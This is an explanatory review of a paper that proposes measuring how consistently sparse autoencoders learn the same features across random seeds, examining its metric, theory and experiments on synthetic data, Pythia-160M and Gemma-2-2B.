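# The position paper on feature consistency in sparse autoencoders

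## What does the paper ask researchers to do, and why?

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to reverse-engineer a neural network into an algorithm that people can understand. One of their main tools is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small second network that breaks the first network's internal states into simpler parts called features. But two SAEs trained on the same data with the same settings can learn different features if they start from different random numbers. In *Position*, a preprint by eight researchers at Carnegie Mellon University, Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025) argued that the field should measure how far features recur from one training run to the next and treat recurrence as a mark of quality. The revised version, *Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in Sparse Autoencoders* (Song, Muhamed and colleagues, 2026), kept the proposal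 and narrowed some of the claims around it. It appeared in July at ACL, a leading conference on computational linguistics.

### What a sparse autoencoder learns

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each layer, it computes a long list of numbers for each token, called the activation vector. Individual neurons are hard to interpret because a single neuron often responds to several unrelated concepts. A common explanation, called superposition, is that the model represents more features than it has dimensions, so the features overlap.

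An SAE tries to undo the overlap. Its encoder turns an activation $\mathbf{x}$ into a list of feature activations, and its decoder rebuilds the original from that list:

$$\mathbf{f}(\mathbf{x}) = \sigma(\mathbf{W}_{enc}\mathbf{x} + \mathbf{b}_{enc}), \qquad \hat{\mathbf{x}} = \mathbf{W}_{dec}\,\mathbf{f}(\mathbf{x}) + \mathbf{b}_{dec}$$

Each entry of $\mathbf{f}(\mathbf{x})$ gives the strength of one feature on this token, and the function $\sigma$ sets most entries to zero. Each column of $\mathbf{W}_{dec}$ is the direction that one feature adds to the reconstruction. The full set of columns is the dictionary. Training minimises

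$$\text{loss} = \sum_i (x_i - \hat{x}_i)^2 + \lambda\, S(\mathbf{f}(\mathbf{x}))$$

The sum over the activation's dimensions $i$ is the reconstruction error, $S$ penalises activity that is not sparse, and $\lambda$ sets the penalty's weight.

The dictionary is overcomplete, meaning it has more features than the activation has dimensions. If the model packs many features into few dimensions, which is called superposition, the SAE needs more features than dimensions to separate them. Song and colleagues trained SAEs with 65,536 features on Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google whose activations have 2,304 dimensions.

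SAE designs differ mainly in how they enforce sparsity. In the Standard SAE, $\sigma$ is a ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, and $S$ is an L1 penalty, which adds up the sizes of the activations. The version that Song and colleagues used multiplies each activation by the length of its decoder column. Without that factor or some limit on the lengths, training could lower the penalty without changing the reconstruction by shrinking every activation and lengthening every column to match. A TopK SAE needs no such penalty because it keeps only the $k$ largest activations for each input and sets the rest to zero. The researcher therefore chooses the number of active features directly.

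The seed, the number that fixes a run's random choices, matters because infinitely many dictionaries can fit the same data equally well when they have more directions than dimensions. Sparsity excludes many of them, but Jedryszek and Crook (2026), in *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization*, argue that sparse activations alone do not single out one solution, so the starting weights help decide where training ends up. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 TopK SAEs on GPT-2 that differed only in their seeds. Many features recurred in nearly every run, while a smaller group recurred in almost none. Taken together, the features in that smaller group still spanned much the same region of activation space each time, although their individual directions differed.

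### The position and the requests

People who train SAEs usually report how well the SAE reconstructs activations and how sparse it is. Song and colleagues want them to report feature consistency too, the degree to which independent training runs learn equivalent features. Under their strict definition, every feature in one run's dictionary should have a counterpart in the other's that points in the same or exactly the opposite direction, regardless of length or order. Their score, PW-MCC, pairs the features of two dictionaries and averages the similarity of the pairs, with a maximum of 1. They cite earlier work that found overlaps between seeds as low as 30%, but respond that TopK SAEs can reach about 0.80 on PW-MCC. Their position depends on this result because a standard that nobody could meet would be of little use.

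The preprint closes with three requests:

- Researchers should routinely report consistency scores, ideally broken down by how often features are active. Rare features tend to recur less, and an overall average can hide this.
- The field should build shared benchmarks for consistency. These could include synthetic data sets in which the true features are known and some are far commoner than others.
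- Researchers should study what determines consistency, including the SAE's design, the optimisation, the data and the choice of metric itself.

### The reasons, and how much of the dictionary each one needs

The most obvious reason is reproducibility. If a second training run yields a different dictionary, another laboratory will struggle to replicate the explanation of a feature or of a circuit, which is a chain of features through which the model computes some result. How much of the dictionary must recur depends on the finding, so a circuit of twenty features can be replicated if those twenty recur. The whole dictionary must recur only for a claim about the full inventory, such as that the dictionary lists every concept a layer represents.

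Consistent features also save labour. A person, or more often a language model, has to read the passages on which a feature is most active and write a description of it, and an SAE may have tens of thousands of features. When features recur, researchers can match them between runs and reuse the descriptions. Each recurring feature saves writing one description, so consistency helps even if only part of the dictionary recurs, but anyone about to retrain an SAE would like to know how large that part will be.

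A company may train an SAE on data it cannot publish and release only the dictionary and the explanations, so outsiders cannot check the explanations against the data. Song and colleagues argue that a feature which emerges in run after run is more likely to reflect a stable pattern in the data than an accident of one run. But that argument applies to individual features, so an outsider who relies on a single explanation needs to know how often that feature reappears across runs, which an average over the dictionary does not show. Outsiders cannot retrain the SAE without the data, so the company would have to publish this information.

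The paper's last reason is that many existing methods assume features are stable. It lists steering, unlearning, bias removal, ablation and stitching, and warns that unstable features leave the reliability of such applications "severely compromised". This warning is too strong for some of them.

One example is unlearning, which tries to remove specific knowledge from a trained model. *SAEs Can Improve Unlearning* (Muhamed, Bonato and colleagues, 2025), which shares three authors with the preprint, selects features that are much more active on the text to be forgotten than on the text to be kept. When enough tokens of an input activate these features, the method clamps them to a large negative value. On hazardous biology questions that the model had answered correctly before, accuracy fell to 29.64%, against 50.00% for the next best method, while general knowledge barely suffered. These results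 came from one published SAE. The method needs only the features it clamps, and even those need not recur if the SAE is retrained, since anyone could run the selection again and test the result.

Steering pushes a model's output toward a concept by adding a direction to its activations. In *Improving Steering Vectors by Targeting Sparse Autoencoder Features*, Chalnev, Siu and Conmy (2024) build a vector that raises one target feature while limiting unintended effects. Here too the feature in use matters most, and the others are used to measure side effects. Some evidence suggests that stability and steering success increase together. Jedryszek and Crook added a penalty on the size of the SAE's weights, using TopK SAEs on the small language model Pythia-70M. The share of live features that recurred across three seeds rose from under 2% to about 35%, and the rate of successful steering rose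 from 6.3% to 13.0%. But the penalty also eliminated roughly 90% of the features, and Jedryszek and Crook credit the better steering to that pruning, so the stability may have been a by-product. They also scored only features that had received a valid explanation.

The paper's case is stronger for ablation, which removes a feature's contribution and lets the network run on. In *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, Li (2026) worked with two vision models, DINOv2 and SigLIP. Li ablated a feature, separately ablated its best match in an SAE from another seed, and compared the two changes in the model's output. A pair passed if the difference between the changes was at most half the size of the first change. Across three settings, between 12% and 70% of matched pairs passed, and none did when Li shuffled the matches. So a researcher who assumes that an ablation will carry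 over to another seed is often wrong. Again, though, only the ablated feature has to recur. A match in direction isn't enough, because two features can point the same way and be active on different parts of an image.

Stitching is the exception among these methods. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, use it to compare SAEs of different sizes. They sort every feature of the larger SAE by its similarity to the features of the smaller one, then add the apparently new features to the smaller SAE and swap the rest in for their counterparts. This uses both dictionaries in full. It also depends on the seed in a way the other methods do not. A feature may be missing from the smaller SAE because of that SAE's size or only because of its random initialization, and comparing two SAEs of the same size trained from different seeds would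 help to tell these causes apart. The older hope of finding canonical features, a unique and complete set of indivisible units, requires the most consistency, since the set is unique only if every feature recurs across seeds.

Most of the reasons, then, call for stability in the features people use, which a score for the whole dictionary measures only indirectly. In the GPT-2 experiments of Gerasimov and colleagues, masking a set of stable features damaged reconstruction and next-word prediction far more than masking four times as many unstable ones, which is a reason not to insist on a perfect score. This result is less reassuring for safety work, where the feature that matters may be one that is almost never active, and masking it would barely change the average prediction loss.

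### Three objections and the replies

Some researchers hold that features from a single run are good enough, and that a fixation on stability could stifle exploration. Song and colleagues accept the value of exploration and limit their demand to claims about causes, safety or canonical structure, where "sufficiently good stability must be quantitatively defined and verified". The division is sensible, but they set no threshold for "sufficiently good", and a low score doesn't necessarily invalidate a study. *How Pruning Reshapes Features* (2026), for example, compares language models before and after some of their weights are removed. Fewer than 4% of features matched between seeds under a strict criterion, yet the match rate fell with heavier pruning in nearly the same way across pairs of seeds. The researchers measured the instability, showed that the trend held despite it, and continued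 with one seed. Song and colleagues recommend this kind of reporting, and here it supported a result that the low score alone would have cast doubt on.

One objection is that circuits and higher-level concepts matter more than individual features. The position paper replies that higher-level understanding needs a firm base, and that circuits become suspect if the features they are built from change between runs. This is right for a circuit written down as a list of particular features, but not for every higher-level finding. *PhysSAE* (2026) applies SAEs to networks that solve differential equations, and reports that matched features from different SAE seeds had a mean cosine similarity of only about 0.35. Its measure of causal localisation nevertheless stayed stable across separately trained copies of the underlying network. Some conclusions are about the collection of features and still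 hold when the individual features change. The position paper's reply would be stronger if it said which kind of conclusion it covers.

The last of the three objections is that the field will settle on stable methods without being told to. Song and colleagues accept that sciences correct themselves, but answer that instability is under-reported even in widely used methods and that shared metrics would speed up the correction. Events since 2025 partly support each side. Several groups have begun studying seed stability, which suggests interest in the problem, though it is hard to know whether the preprint prompted them. But in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin audited SAEBench, the field's de facto standard test suite, and concluded that two of its metrics should not be used to evaluate SAEs and that the others are noisier than people had assumed. Self-correction had evidently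 not kept poor measures out of common use. The audit also gives reason for caution about shared metrics, because a new standard metric can spread before anyone has tested it properly.

### What changed between 2025 and 2026

The preprint's full title began with "Position". The ACL version drops that word and reads more like a research article with a recommendation attached. It also moves the objections and replies from the body to an appendix. The preprint's abstract demanded that the field "prioritize" consistency. The ACL abstract instead proposes reporting it as a standard axis of evaluation, although the title still uses "prioritize".

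Several claims are more modest in the later version. Song and colleagues now say that they favor TopK SAEs only for run-to-run consistency, not as the best SAEs overall. These SAEs can be sensitive to their settings and can fragment concepts. In the preprint, the researchers treated similar explanations of matched features as a sign that the features do the same job. They now call such similarity a partial proxy for usefulness in steering or circuit tracing. They also state that consistency does not replace tests of faithfulness, which check whether an explanation reflects what the model computes. Finally, they acknowledge that their metric could lead researchers to overlook features for minority groups or low-resource languages, because these features may be rare and recur less often.

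The most practical change is in when to compute the score. The 2026 text recommends it mainly for work on new SAE architectures, for benchmarks and for SAEs that many people will share, and less for one-off studies. The extra compute alone would justify this distinction. The paper reports that two or three training runs are enough for a stable average, but that still doubles or triples the training compute, and the work of matching features grows with the cube of the dictionary's size. The maker of a shared SAE does this once for all later users. Someone studying five features in a single SAE would learn more from checking whether those five appear again in an SAE trained with a second seed.

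## How does the metric work, and does it track the true features?

Song and colleagues call their strict definition strong feature consistency. In symbols, if $\mathbf{A}$ and $\mathbf{A}'$ are the decoder matrices from two training runs, it requires that

$$\mathbf{A}' = \mathbf{A}\mathbf{P}\mathbf{D}$$

Here $\mathbf{P}$ is a permutation matrix, which reorders the columns, and $\mathbf{D}$ is a diagonal matrix with no zeros on its diagonal, which rescales each column and may flip its sign. The definition ignores the columns' order and length because neither affects the reconstruction. If a column is longer, a smaller activation gives the same result.

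### Matching two dictionaries

Two real dictionaries almost never meet this definition exactly, so PW-MCC (pairwise dictionary mean correlation coefficient) gives a grade instead. It compares directions by cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for perpendicular ones. For two dictionaries of $d$ features each,

$$\text{PW-MCC}(\mathbf{A},\mathbf{A}') = \frac{1}{d}\,\max_{\pi}\sum_{i=1}^{d}\frac{|\langle \mathbf{a}_i,\mathbf{a}'_{\pi(i)}\rangle|}{\|\mathbf{a}_i\|\,\|\mathbf{a}'_{\pi(i)}\|}$$

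where $\pi$ runs over all the ways of pairing each feature of one run with a different feature of the other.

The choice of pairing can change the score a good deal. Suppose that each run learned three features, with these cosines between them:

| | Run 2, feature 1 | Run 2, feature 2 | Run 2, feature 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run 1, feature 1 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.10 |
| Run 1, feature 2 | 0.85 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
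| Run 1, feature 3 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.95 |

A greedy method picks the highest remaining cosine at each step. It picks 0.95, then 0.90, which leaves 0.20 for the last pair and an average of 0.68. The best matching omits the 0.90 pair and uses 0.80, 0.85 and 0.95, which average 0.87. Pairing every feature with its closest match would raise the average to 0.90, but it would count the first feature of run 2 twice and the second not at all.

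The Hungarian algorithm finds the best matching without trying every possible one, but its running time grows with the cube of the dictionary size, so a dictionary four times as large takes about 64 times as long. Song and colleagues needed a few hours on a multi-core processor to match 65,536 features. With more than two runs, they average the score over all pairs of runs.

GT-MCC (ground-truth MCC) is the same calculation with the true dictionary in place of the second run's. Researchers can compute it only on synthetic data, where they chose the true features. If the two dictionaries differ in size, the average covers only as many pairs as there are features in the smaller one.

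The absolute value in the PW-MCC formula is questionable because it treats opposite directions as a perfect match. That makes sense if activations can be negative, since a negative amount of one direction is a positive amount of its opposite. But a ReLU makes activations non-negative, so a feature can only add its direction, and two opposite features push the reconstruction in opposite ways. Reporting the score with and without the absolute value would show how often PW-MCC matches such features.

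### What unrelated dictionaries would score

Two unrelated dictionaries do not score 0. Each feature has many candidates to choose from, and in a space of few dimensions one of them is bound to lie fairly close. Song and colleagues report their scores without subtracting this chance level. The estimate below is not theirs, but it needs only a standard fact: for two random directions in $m$ dimensions, the squared cosine $c^2$ follows a Beta distribution,

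$$c^2 \sim \text{Beta}\!\left(\tfrac{1}{2},\tfrac{m-1}{2}\right)$$

A rough guide to the best match among $N$ candidates is the value of $|c|$ that one random direction in $N$ exceeds.

| Dimensions $m$ | Candidates $N$ | Approximate chance level |
|---|---|---|
| 768 | 16,384 | 0.14 |
| 8 | 16 | 0.64 |
| 20 | 80 | 0.53 |
| 20 | 800 | 0.66 |

The average best match is slightly higher than these values, but one-to-one matching lowers the score because several features may share the same best match. The figures could therefore be off by a few hundredths. The first row uses the size of the SAEs that Song and colleagues trained on the language model Pythia-160M, where a score near 0.80 is far above chance. The other rows use the sizes from their synthetic experiments, where chance alone produces more than half the maximum score.

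### Why two runs might agree at all

Infinitely many overcomplete dictionaries can fit the same data, so agreement between runs needs an explanation. Song and colleagues find one in sparsity. Call a vector $k$-sparse if at most $k$ of its entries are non-zero. A dictionary satisfies the spark condition if no two different $k$-sparse vectors produce the same activation:

$$\mathbf{A}\mathbf{f} = \mathbf{A}\mathbf{f}' \;\Rightarrow\; \mathbf{f} = \mathbf{f}' \qquad \text{for all } k\text{-sparse } \mathbf{f}, \mathbf{f}'$$

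This is the same as requiring every set of $2k$ columns to be linearly independent, which is possible only if $2k \le m$. When $2k \le m$, almost every matrix satisfies the condition, as Garfinkle and Hillar (2016) point out in *On the uniqueness and stability of dictionaries for sparse representation of noisy signals*.

The main theorem comes from Hillar and Sommer (2011), in *When can dictionary learning uniquely recover sparse data from subsamples?* They proved that there is a set of $k$-sparse vectors that guarantees strong feature consistency. If a dictionary satisfying the spark condition turns these vectors into data, then any dictionary of the same size that reproduces the data with $k$-sparse codes must match the original up to order and scaling.

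The proof works by counting. All data points that use the same $k$ features lie in the $k$-dimensional subspace spanned by those features. If there are enough such points, at least $k$ of them must also share a set of features in the rival dictionary, because that dictionary has a limited number of sets. Those $k$ points span the whole subspace, so the two dictionaries agree on it. Repeating this for every set of $k$ features and intersecting the subspaces eventually isolates single lines, each of which is the direction of one feature.

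Song and colleagues still had to connect the spark condition to something an SAE does. They use what they call the round-trip property: if the decoder turns a $k$-sparse code into an activation, the encoder $E$ recovers the code exactly, so that $E(\mathbf{A}\mathbf{f}) = \mathbf{f}$. The spark condition follows almost at once. Suppose $\mathbf{A}\mathbf{f} = \mathbf{A}\mathbf{f}'$. The encoder gives one output for one input, so

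$$\mathbf{f} = E(\mathbf{A}\mathbf{f}) = E(\mathbf{A}\mathbf{f}') = \mathbf{f}'$$

The argument is valid. The trouble is with what it assumes.

### How far the guarantee reaches

One difficulty is the amount of data. For a dictionary of $d$ features, the theorem uses $k\binom{d}{k}^2$ samples. With 16 features and $k=3$, that is 940,800 samples, while the matching synthetic experiment used 50,000. With 16,384 features and $k=20$, a setting Song and colleagues used on Pythia-160M, it is about $10^{133}$.

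Hillar and Sommer also proved that $k+1$ random samples from each set of $k$ features are enough with probability one, and the small experiment can meet this requirement. It comes to 2,240 samples, and 50,000 random draws would give each set about 89. For the large case, the requirement is still about $10^{67}$ samples, and the SAE trained on 500 million tokens. These numbers are sufficient but not necessary, and Hillar and Sommer mention computer experiments in which less data was enough. But the theorem can't be used to explain why two SAEs on a language model agree.

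The round trip is a more basic problem. A few lines of algebra, not taken from the paper, show that an encoder built from one matrix, a bias and a simple activation function cannot make an exact round trip if $k \ge 2$ and the dictionary is overcomplete. Let $\mathbf{M} = \mathbf{W}_{enc}\mathbf{A}$, and take a code in which only features $i$ and $j$ are active, with positive strengths $s$ and $t$. The activation function leaves the value of an active feature unchanged, so recovering feature $i$ requires

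$$M_{ii}\,s + M_{ij}\,t + b_i = s \qquad \text{for all } s, t > 0$$

The right-hand side does not depend on $t$, so $M_{ij} = 0$. Varying $s$ then gives $M_{ii} = 1$ and $b_i = 0$. This holds for every pair of features, so $\mathbf{M}$ must be the $d \times d$ identity matrix, which has rank $d$. But $\mathbf{M}$ is a product through only $m$ dimensions, so its rank is at most $m$, which is less than $d$.

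O'Neill, Gumran and Klindt (2024), in *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders*, had already proved a closely related result, also from the rank of this product. They use the term "amortisation gap" for the accuracy an SAE loses by computing its codes in one fast pass instead of searching for the best code for each input. *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts* (2026) still describes the standard encoder as restricted in this way.

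Learned dictionaries may still satisfy the spark condition, but the encoder cannot be used to certify that they do. Perfect reconstruction is impossible for the same reason. If the dictionary satisfies the spark condition, reconstructing every $k$-sparse combination perfectly would amount to an exact round trip.

The remaining possibility is an approximate guarantee. O'Neill and colleagues note that their proof concerns recovering every possible code exactly, and that an encoder may still do well on most typical data. An approximate round trip also gives an approximate version of the spark condition, since two codes that produce the same activation can then differ by at most twice the round-trip error. Garfinkle and Hillar extended the uniqueness theorem to noisy data, with an error in the dictionary that grows in proportion to the reconstruction error, but their version still needs about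 $10^{71}$ samples for the Pythia-sized dictionary.

The two versions of the position paper differ on this point. In the preprint, Song and colleagues required the exact property and wrote that TopK training "directly optimizes for the mathematical prerequisites" of the theorem. In the ACL version, they require only near-zero reconstruction error and an approximate round trip, and say that a high score on a real language model is no formal guarantee. The later wording is right. The theory makes it plausible that sparse dictionaries can be unique, but the case for PW-MCC has to rest on experiments.

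### Experiments with known features

Song and colleagues generate the synthetic data the way the theory describes. They draw a random true dictionary, and for each data point they pick $k$ features at random and give them Gaussian strengths. The SAE is given only the sums of these scaled features. The table shows their results beside the chance estimates. The last four chance levels assume 20 dimensions, the number the paper lists for its later experiments with clustered features.

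| Features learned / true | SAE | Score | Result | Chance (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 / 16 | TopK | GT-MCC | 0.97 | 0.64 |
| 16 / 16 | Standard | GT-MCC | 0.63 | 0.64 |
| 160 / 80 | TopK | GT-MCC | 0.95 | 0.58 |
| 160 / 80 | TopK | PW-MCC | 0.77 | 0.58 |
| 80 / 800 | TopK | GT-MCC | 0.75 | 0.66 |
| 80 / 800 | TopK | PW-MCC | 0.60 | 0.53 |

In the matched setting, with 8 dimensions, 16 true features and $k=3$, the TopK SAE recovered the true dictionary almost perfectly. The Standard SAE's score rose to 0.72 during training and then fell to 0.63, about what a random dictionary would get, so the final score isn't evidence of partial success. The SAE may still have learned some correct features, because a dictionary with some correct features and several near-duplicates could have the same average.

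The comparison may also be unfair to the Standard SAE. Gaussian strengths are negative half the time, but ReLU activations cannot be negative. A Standard SAE would therefore need two opposite features for each true one, 32 in all, but it had only 16. A TopK encoder that keeps negative values, like the one in the paper's proof, avoids this problem. Some of the gap between 0.97 and 0.63 might come from how the two SAEs handle signs rather than how they enforce sparsity.

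Song and colleagues also trained each kind of SAE from five seeds and found that PW-MCC followed GT-MCC through training and ended at a similar value. They conclude that PW-MCC can stand in for GT-MCC when the true features are unknown. But the agreement at the end of training was close to inevitable. If two runs are both near the truth, they must be near each other, and if both are at chance, the two scores coincide because the dictionaries have the same size. The parallel rise of the TopK curves is better evidence. The mismatched sizes provide a still better test, because the two scores could differ in that setting.

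#### Too many features, or too few

With 160 learned features for 80 true ones, GT-MCC was 0.95 but PW-MCC was only 0.77. Song and colleagues attribute the difference to selection ambiguity, in which a dictionary with more features than it needs learns several good versions of the same true feature, and different runs keep different versions. For example, suppose the true features are two perpendicular directions, $u$ and $v$. One run learns $u, u, v$ and the other learns $u, v, v$. Both runs recover both true features, so GT-MCC is 1 for each. But the best matching between the runs pairs $u$ with $u$, $v$ with $v$, and the spare $u$ with the spare $v$, so PW-MCC is 0.67.

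Part of the difference arises because GT-MCC averages only the 80 best matches, while PW-MCC averages over all 160 features. In Garfinkle and Hillar's theorem, the number of true features guaranteed to be recovered shrinks as the learned dictionary outgrows the true one. For $k \ge 2$, the theorem guarantees nothing once the learned dictionary is twice as large, as it is here.

With 80 learned features for 800 true ones, both scores were low, at 0.75 for the match to the true features and 0.60 for PW-MCC. Song and colleagues interpret the joint decline as a sign that both scores respond to a lack of capacity. Both results are weaker than they look when compared with chance. Eight hundred directions fill a 20-dimensional space so densely that a random vector has a cosine of about 0.66 with the nearest one. The SAE's 0.75 is only about a quarter of the way from 0.66 to a perfect score, and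 PW-MCC is an even smaller fraction of the way from its own chance level.

A variation on this experiment shows more clearly that the two scores can change independently. The researchers divided the 800 true features into equal clusters and drew each data point's features from a single cluster. As the number of clusters rose from 1 to 100, agreement between runs (PW-MCC) increased from 0.621 to 0.665, while the match to the true features (GT-MCC) stayed near 0.74.

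PW-MCC tracks the true features well when the dictionary is the right size, and only loosely otherwise. Song and colleagues describe it as a practical lower bound on GT-MCC. Their results fit that description, but the formula doesn't guarantee it, because two runs can make the same mistake. Nobody knows how many true features a language model has, or whether such a number exists, so nobody can tell whether a real SAE's dictionary is the right size.

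#### Common and rare concepts

Some words and concepts are far more common than others, roughly following Zipf's law, under which the frequency of an item falls in proportion to its rank. To imitate this, Song and colleagues gave the clusters unequal probabilities. With 10 clusters of 80 features, an SAE of 80 features divided its dictionary approximately as

$$D_i \approx d_{sae}\,\frac{p_i^{\beta}}{\sum_j p_j^{\beta}}, \qquad \beta \approx 1.34$$

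where $p_i$ is the probability of cluster $i$ and $D_i$ is the number of learned features matched to it. An exponent of 1 would mean shares in proportion to frequency. At 1.34, common concepts get more than that. The most common cluster supplies 34% of the data and, by this formula, gets about 36 of the 80 features. The rarest supplies 3.4% and gets one or two. Three steeper frequency distributions gave exponents from about 1.26 to 1.46.

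Song and colleagues infer that a single SAE can be too large for some concepts and too small for others. It may learn more features for a common cluster than the cluster truly has, which brings back selection ambiguity, and too few for a rare cluster. The 10-cluster runs could not show a common cluster getting too many features, because the whole dictionary was only as large as one cluster. A larger simulation, with 50,000 clusters and 400,000 true features, made this possible. Features that were active more often matched better between runs, and this relationship was weak for dictionaries of 80 or 160 features and strong at 10,000. It is the most useful prediction from the synthetic work because researchers can test it on a language model, where they can measure activation frequencies without knowing the true features.

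#### Choosing the wrong $k$

In all these TopK experiments, the SAE's $k$ equalled the true number of active features. In practice, researchers have to guess that number. Song and colleagues tested the effect of a wrong guess by trying every even $k$ from 2 to 16 on 8-dimensional data with 40 true features, 8 of them active at a time. GT-MCC peaked at the true value of 8. It fell steeply for smaller $k$ and gently for larger $k$, so they advise guessing high, by a factor of perhaps 1.2 to 1.5. They also recommend trying several values of $k$ on real data and looking for the one with the highest consistency.

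The experiment is a poor basis for that last recommendation. Its data have only 8 dimensions, and the spark condition for $k=8$ needs at least 16, so the theory doesn't cover them. In 8 dimensions, any 8 independent directions can rebuild any data point exactly, so sparsity hardly constrains the dictionary. The peak was also in GT-MCC, which nobody can compute on a real model. In the same appendix, Song and colleagues warn that too small a $k$ may produce a high PW-MCC and poor reconstruction, because the runs find the same incomplete set of features. If so, the $k$ with the highest consistency could be well below the true $k$, on the side where recovery falls fastest.

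## How consistent are sparse autoencoders trained on language models?

In their language model experiments, Song and colleagues tried six settings for each type of SAE and reported the one with the most consistent features, as measured by PW-MCC. For Pythia-160M, they trained SAEs with 16,384 features from three seeds each. For Gemma-2-2B, the SAEs had 65,536 features, and matching that many took so much computation that they compared only two seeds. They trained every SAE on 500 million tokens from the Pile, a large collection of text. They took activations from the residual stream, the running total that each layer of a model reads and adds to, after layer 8 in Pythia and layer 12 in Gemma.

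The table gives the PW-MCC of all seven types, with the best setting in brackets. A decimal in brackets is the weight of the sparsity penalty.

| SAE type | How it enforces sparsity | Pythia-160M | Gemma-2-2B |
|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | Keeps the $k$ largest activations for each token | 0.818 ($k=20$) | 0.790 ($k=80$) |
| BatchTopK | Keeps the largest activations in a batch, $k$ per token on average | 0.766 ($k=20$) | 0.740 ($k=80$) |
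| Gated | Decides separately whether a feature is active and how strongly, with an L1 penalty | 0.737 (0.06) | 0.703 (0.04) |
| Matryoshka | Works like BatchTopK, but smaller nested parts of the dictionary must also reconstruct the activation | 0.627 ($k=20$) | 0.584 ($k=80$) |
| P-Anneal | Starts with an L1 penalty and gradually makes it more like a count of active features | 0.611 (0.025) | 0.573 (0.025) |
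| JumpReLU | Learns a threshold for each feature and aims for a target number of active features | 0.495 (target 40) | 0.741 (target 40) |
| Standard | Uses ReLU with an L1 penalty | 0.474 (0.06) | 0.572 (0.03) |

All of these scores are far above the chance level, which is roughly 0.14 for the Pythia dictionaries and 0.09 for the Gemma ones. TopK scores highest on both models, but the rest of the order is less settled. JumpReLU is second to last on Pythia and almost level with BatchTopK on Gemma. During training on Pythia, BatchTopK started below Gated but later overtook it, and its score was still rising at the end, so the ranking depends partly on when training stops.

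Song and colleagues also write that SAEs that directly control the number of active features consistently beat those with an L1 penalty, but their table contradicts this. Gated SAEs, which use an L1 penalty, beat Matryoshka SAEs on both models and JumpReLU SAEs on Pythia.

### The choice of settings

On Pythia, five of the seven SAE types did best at the sparsest setting tested. For TopK, BatchTopK and Matryoshka this was $k=20$, the lowest value in a range up to 640. For Standard and P-Anneal it was the strongest penalty. A better value may lie outside the range in these cases, so the Standard SAE's 0.474 could be too low and the gap between Standard and TopK too wide. The problem is smaller on Gemma, where only P-Anneal did best at the edge of its range.

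The scores are also the best that each type achieved, so someone who chooses settings for another reason should expect lower consistency. Song and colleagues say that they saw no strong trade-off between reconstruction and consistency when comparing types, because types with similar reconstruction differed in PW-MCC. Within TopK, however, they note that reconstruction keeps improving as $k$ rises. On Pythia, consistency was highest at the lowest $k$, so raising $k$ for better reconstruction would have reduced consistency.

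### What the average hides

For the TopK SAE on Pythia, Song and colleagues sorted the matched pairs from two runs by how often the features were active.

| Active per million tokens | Mean cosine similarity | Standard deviation | Features |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1–2.4 | 0.51 | 0.28 | 127 |
| 2.4–54.1 | 0.74 | 0.30 | 2,542 |
| 54.1–1,200 | 0.84 | 0.21 | 10,013 |
| 1,200–26,700 | 0.89 | 0.16 | 3,548 |
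| 26,700–592,200 | 0.96 | 0.09 | 33 |

Similarity rises with frequency, as it did in the largest synthetic experiment. The two extremes, 0.51 and 0.96, together cover only 160 features, about 1% of the dictionary. The second row matters more in practice because it covers over 2,500 features. Its standard deviation of nearly 0.3 means that many of these features had a close counterpart in the other run, while many others had nothing similar.

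Part of the trend may arise because Song and colleagues assigned each pair the lower of its two features' frequencies. If the matching pairs a common feature with an unrelated rare one, the pair counts as rare, which puts bad matches in the upper rows of the table. Sorting pairs by frequency in only one of the runs would avoid this.

### Do matched features get the same description?

Two features with similar directions should respond to similar text. To test this, Song and colleagues collected the ten passages that activated each feature most strongly and had GPT-4.1, a language model from OpenAI, describe what the passages had in common. GPT-4.1 then rated how similar the descriptions were for the two features in each matched pair, from 1 to 10. Each rating below is an average over 20 pairs.

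| Cosine similarity | Mean rating | Matched pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 0.07–0.11 | 1.71 | 34 |
| 0.11–0.19 | 2.19 | 311 |
| 0.19–0.34 | 3.27 | 975 |
| 0.34–0.58 | 4.12 | 1,423 |
| 0.58–1.00 | 8.28 | 13,640 |

About 17% of the pairs fall below 0.58, and the descriptions of their two features mostly don't match. In one of the least similar pairs, GPT-4.1 described the first feature as active on mathematical markup and the second as active at the start of code blocks in two programming languages. In one of the most similar pairs, both features were active on the word "births" in Wikipedia category tags. There are exceptions, such as a pair from the 0.34–0.58 row that scored 9 because both features responded to the word "yellow".

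The last row covers too wide a range of similarity to be of much use. It holds 83% of the pairs, and a researcher who wants to know how similar two features must be to count as the same would need separate ratings for similarities of 0.6, 0.7 and 0.9.

Automated descriptions have also drawn criticism. Usually, one language model describes a feature and another tests the description by using it to predict where the feature will be active. In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026) varied four parts of this procedure: the text dataset, the random draw of examples, the model that writes the descriptions and the wording of the descriptions. Together these choices affected the scores more than the type of SAE did, across two language models and four scoring methods. For one scoring method on Pythia-160M, the random draw alone accounted for 59% of the variance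 and the type of SAE for less than 7%. The overlap between the ten best-scoring features under one draw and the ten best under another was often no greater than chance.

This criticism only somewhat weakens the test by Song and colleagues. They compared descriptions with each other and never scored them against activations, and they used the same procedure for every row, so the procedure alone cannot explain the rise from 1.71 to 8.28. Van der Ben and colleagues found that the descriptions stayed similar even when the scores changed a great deal. This supports the test by suggesting that descriptions are fairly repeatable, but it also means that two descriptions can agree without being accurate. The top ten passages show only where a feature is most active, so two features could share those passages and differ wherever they are less active. The ratings are good evidence that similar directions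 get similar labels, but weaker evidence that the features do the same thing.

### The opposite result

The best-known study of the problem conflicts with the finding that TopK SAEs are the most consistent. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained TopK SAEs from different seeds on the same data in the same order. Two SAEs with 131,000 features each, trained on Llama 3 8B, shared only 30% of their features. On GPT-2, they found more overlap between seeds for ReLU and Gated SAEs than for TopK SAEs. They report that the ReLU advantage held when they controlled for sparsity.

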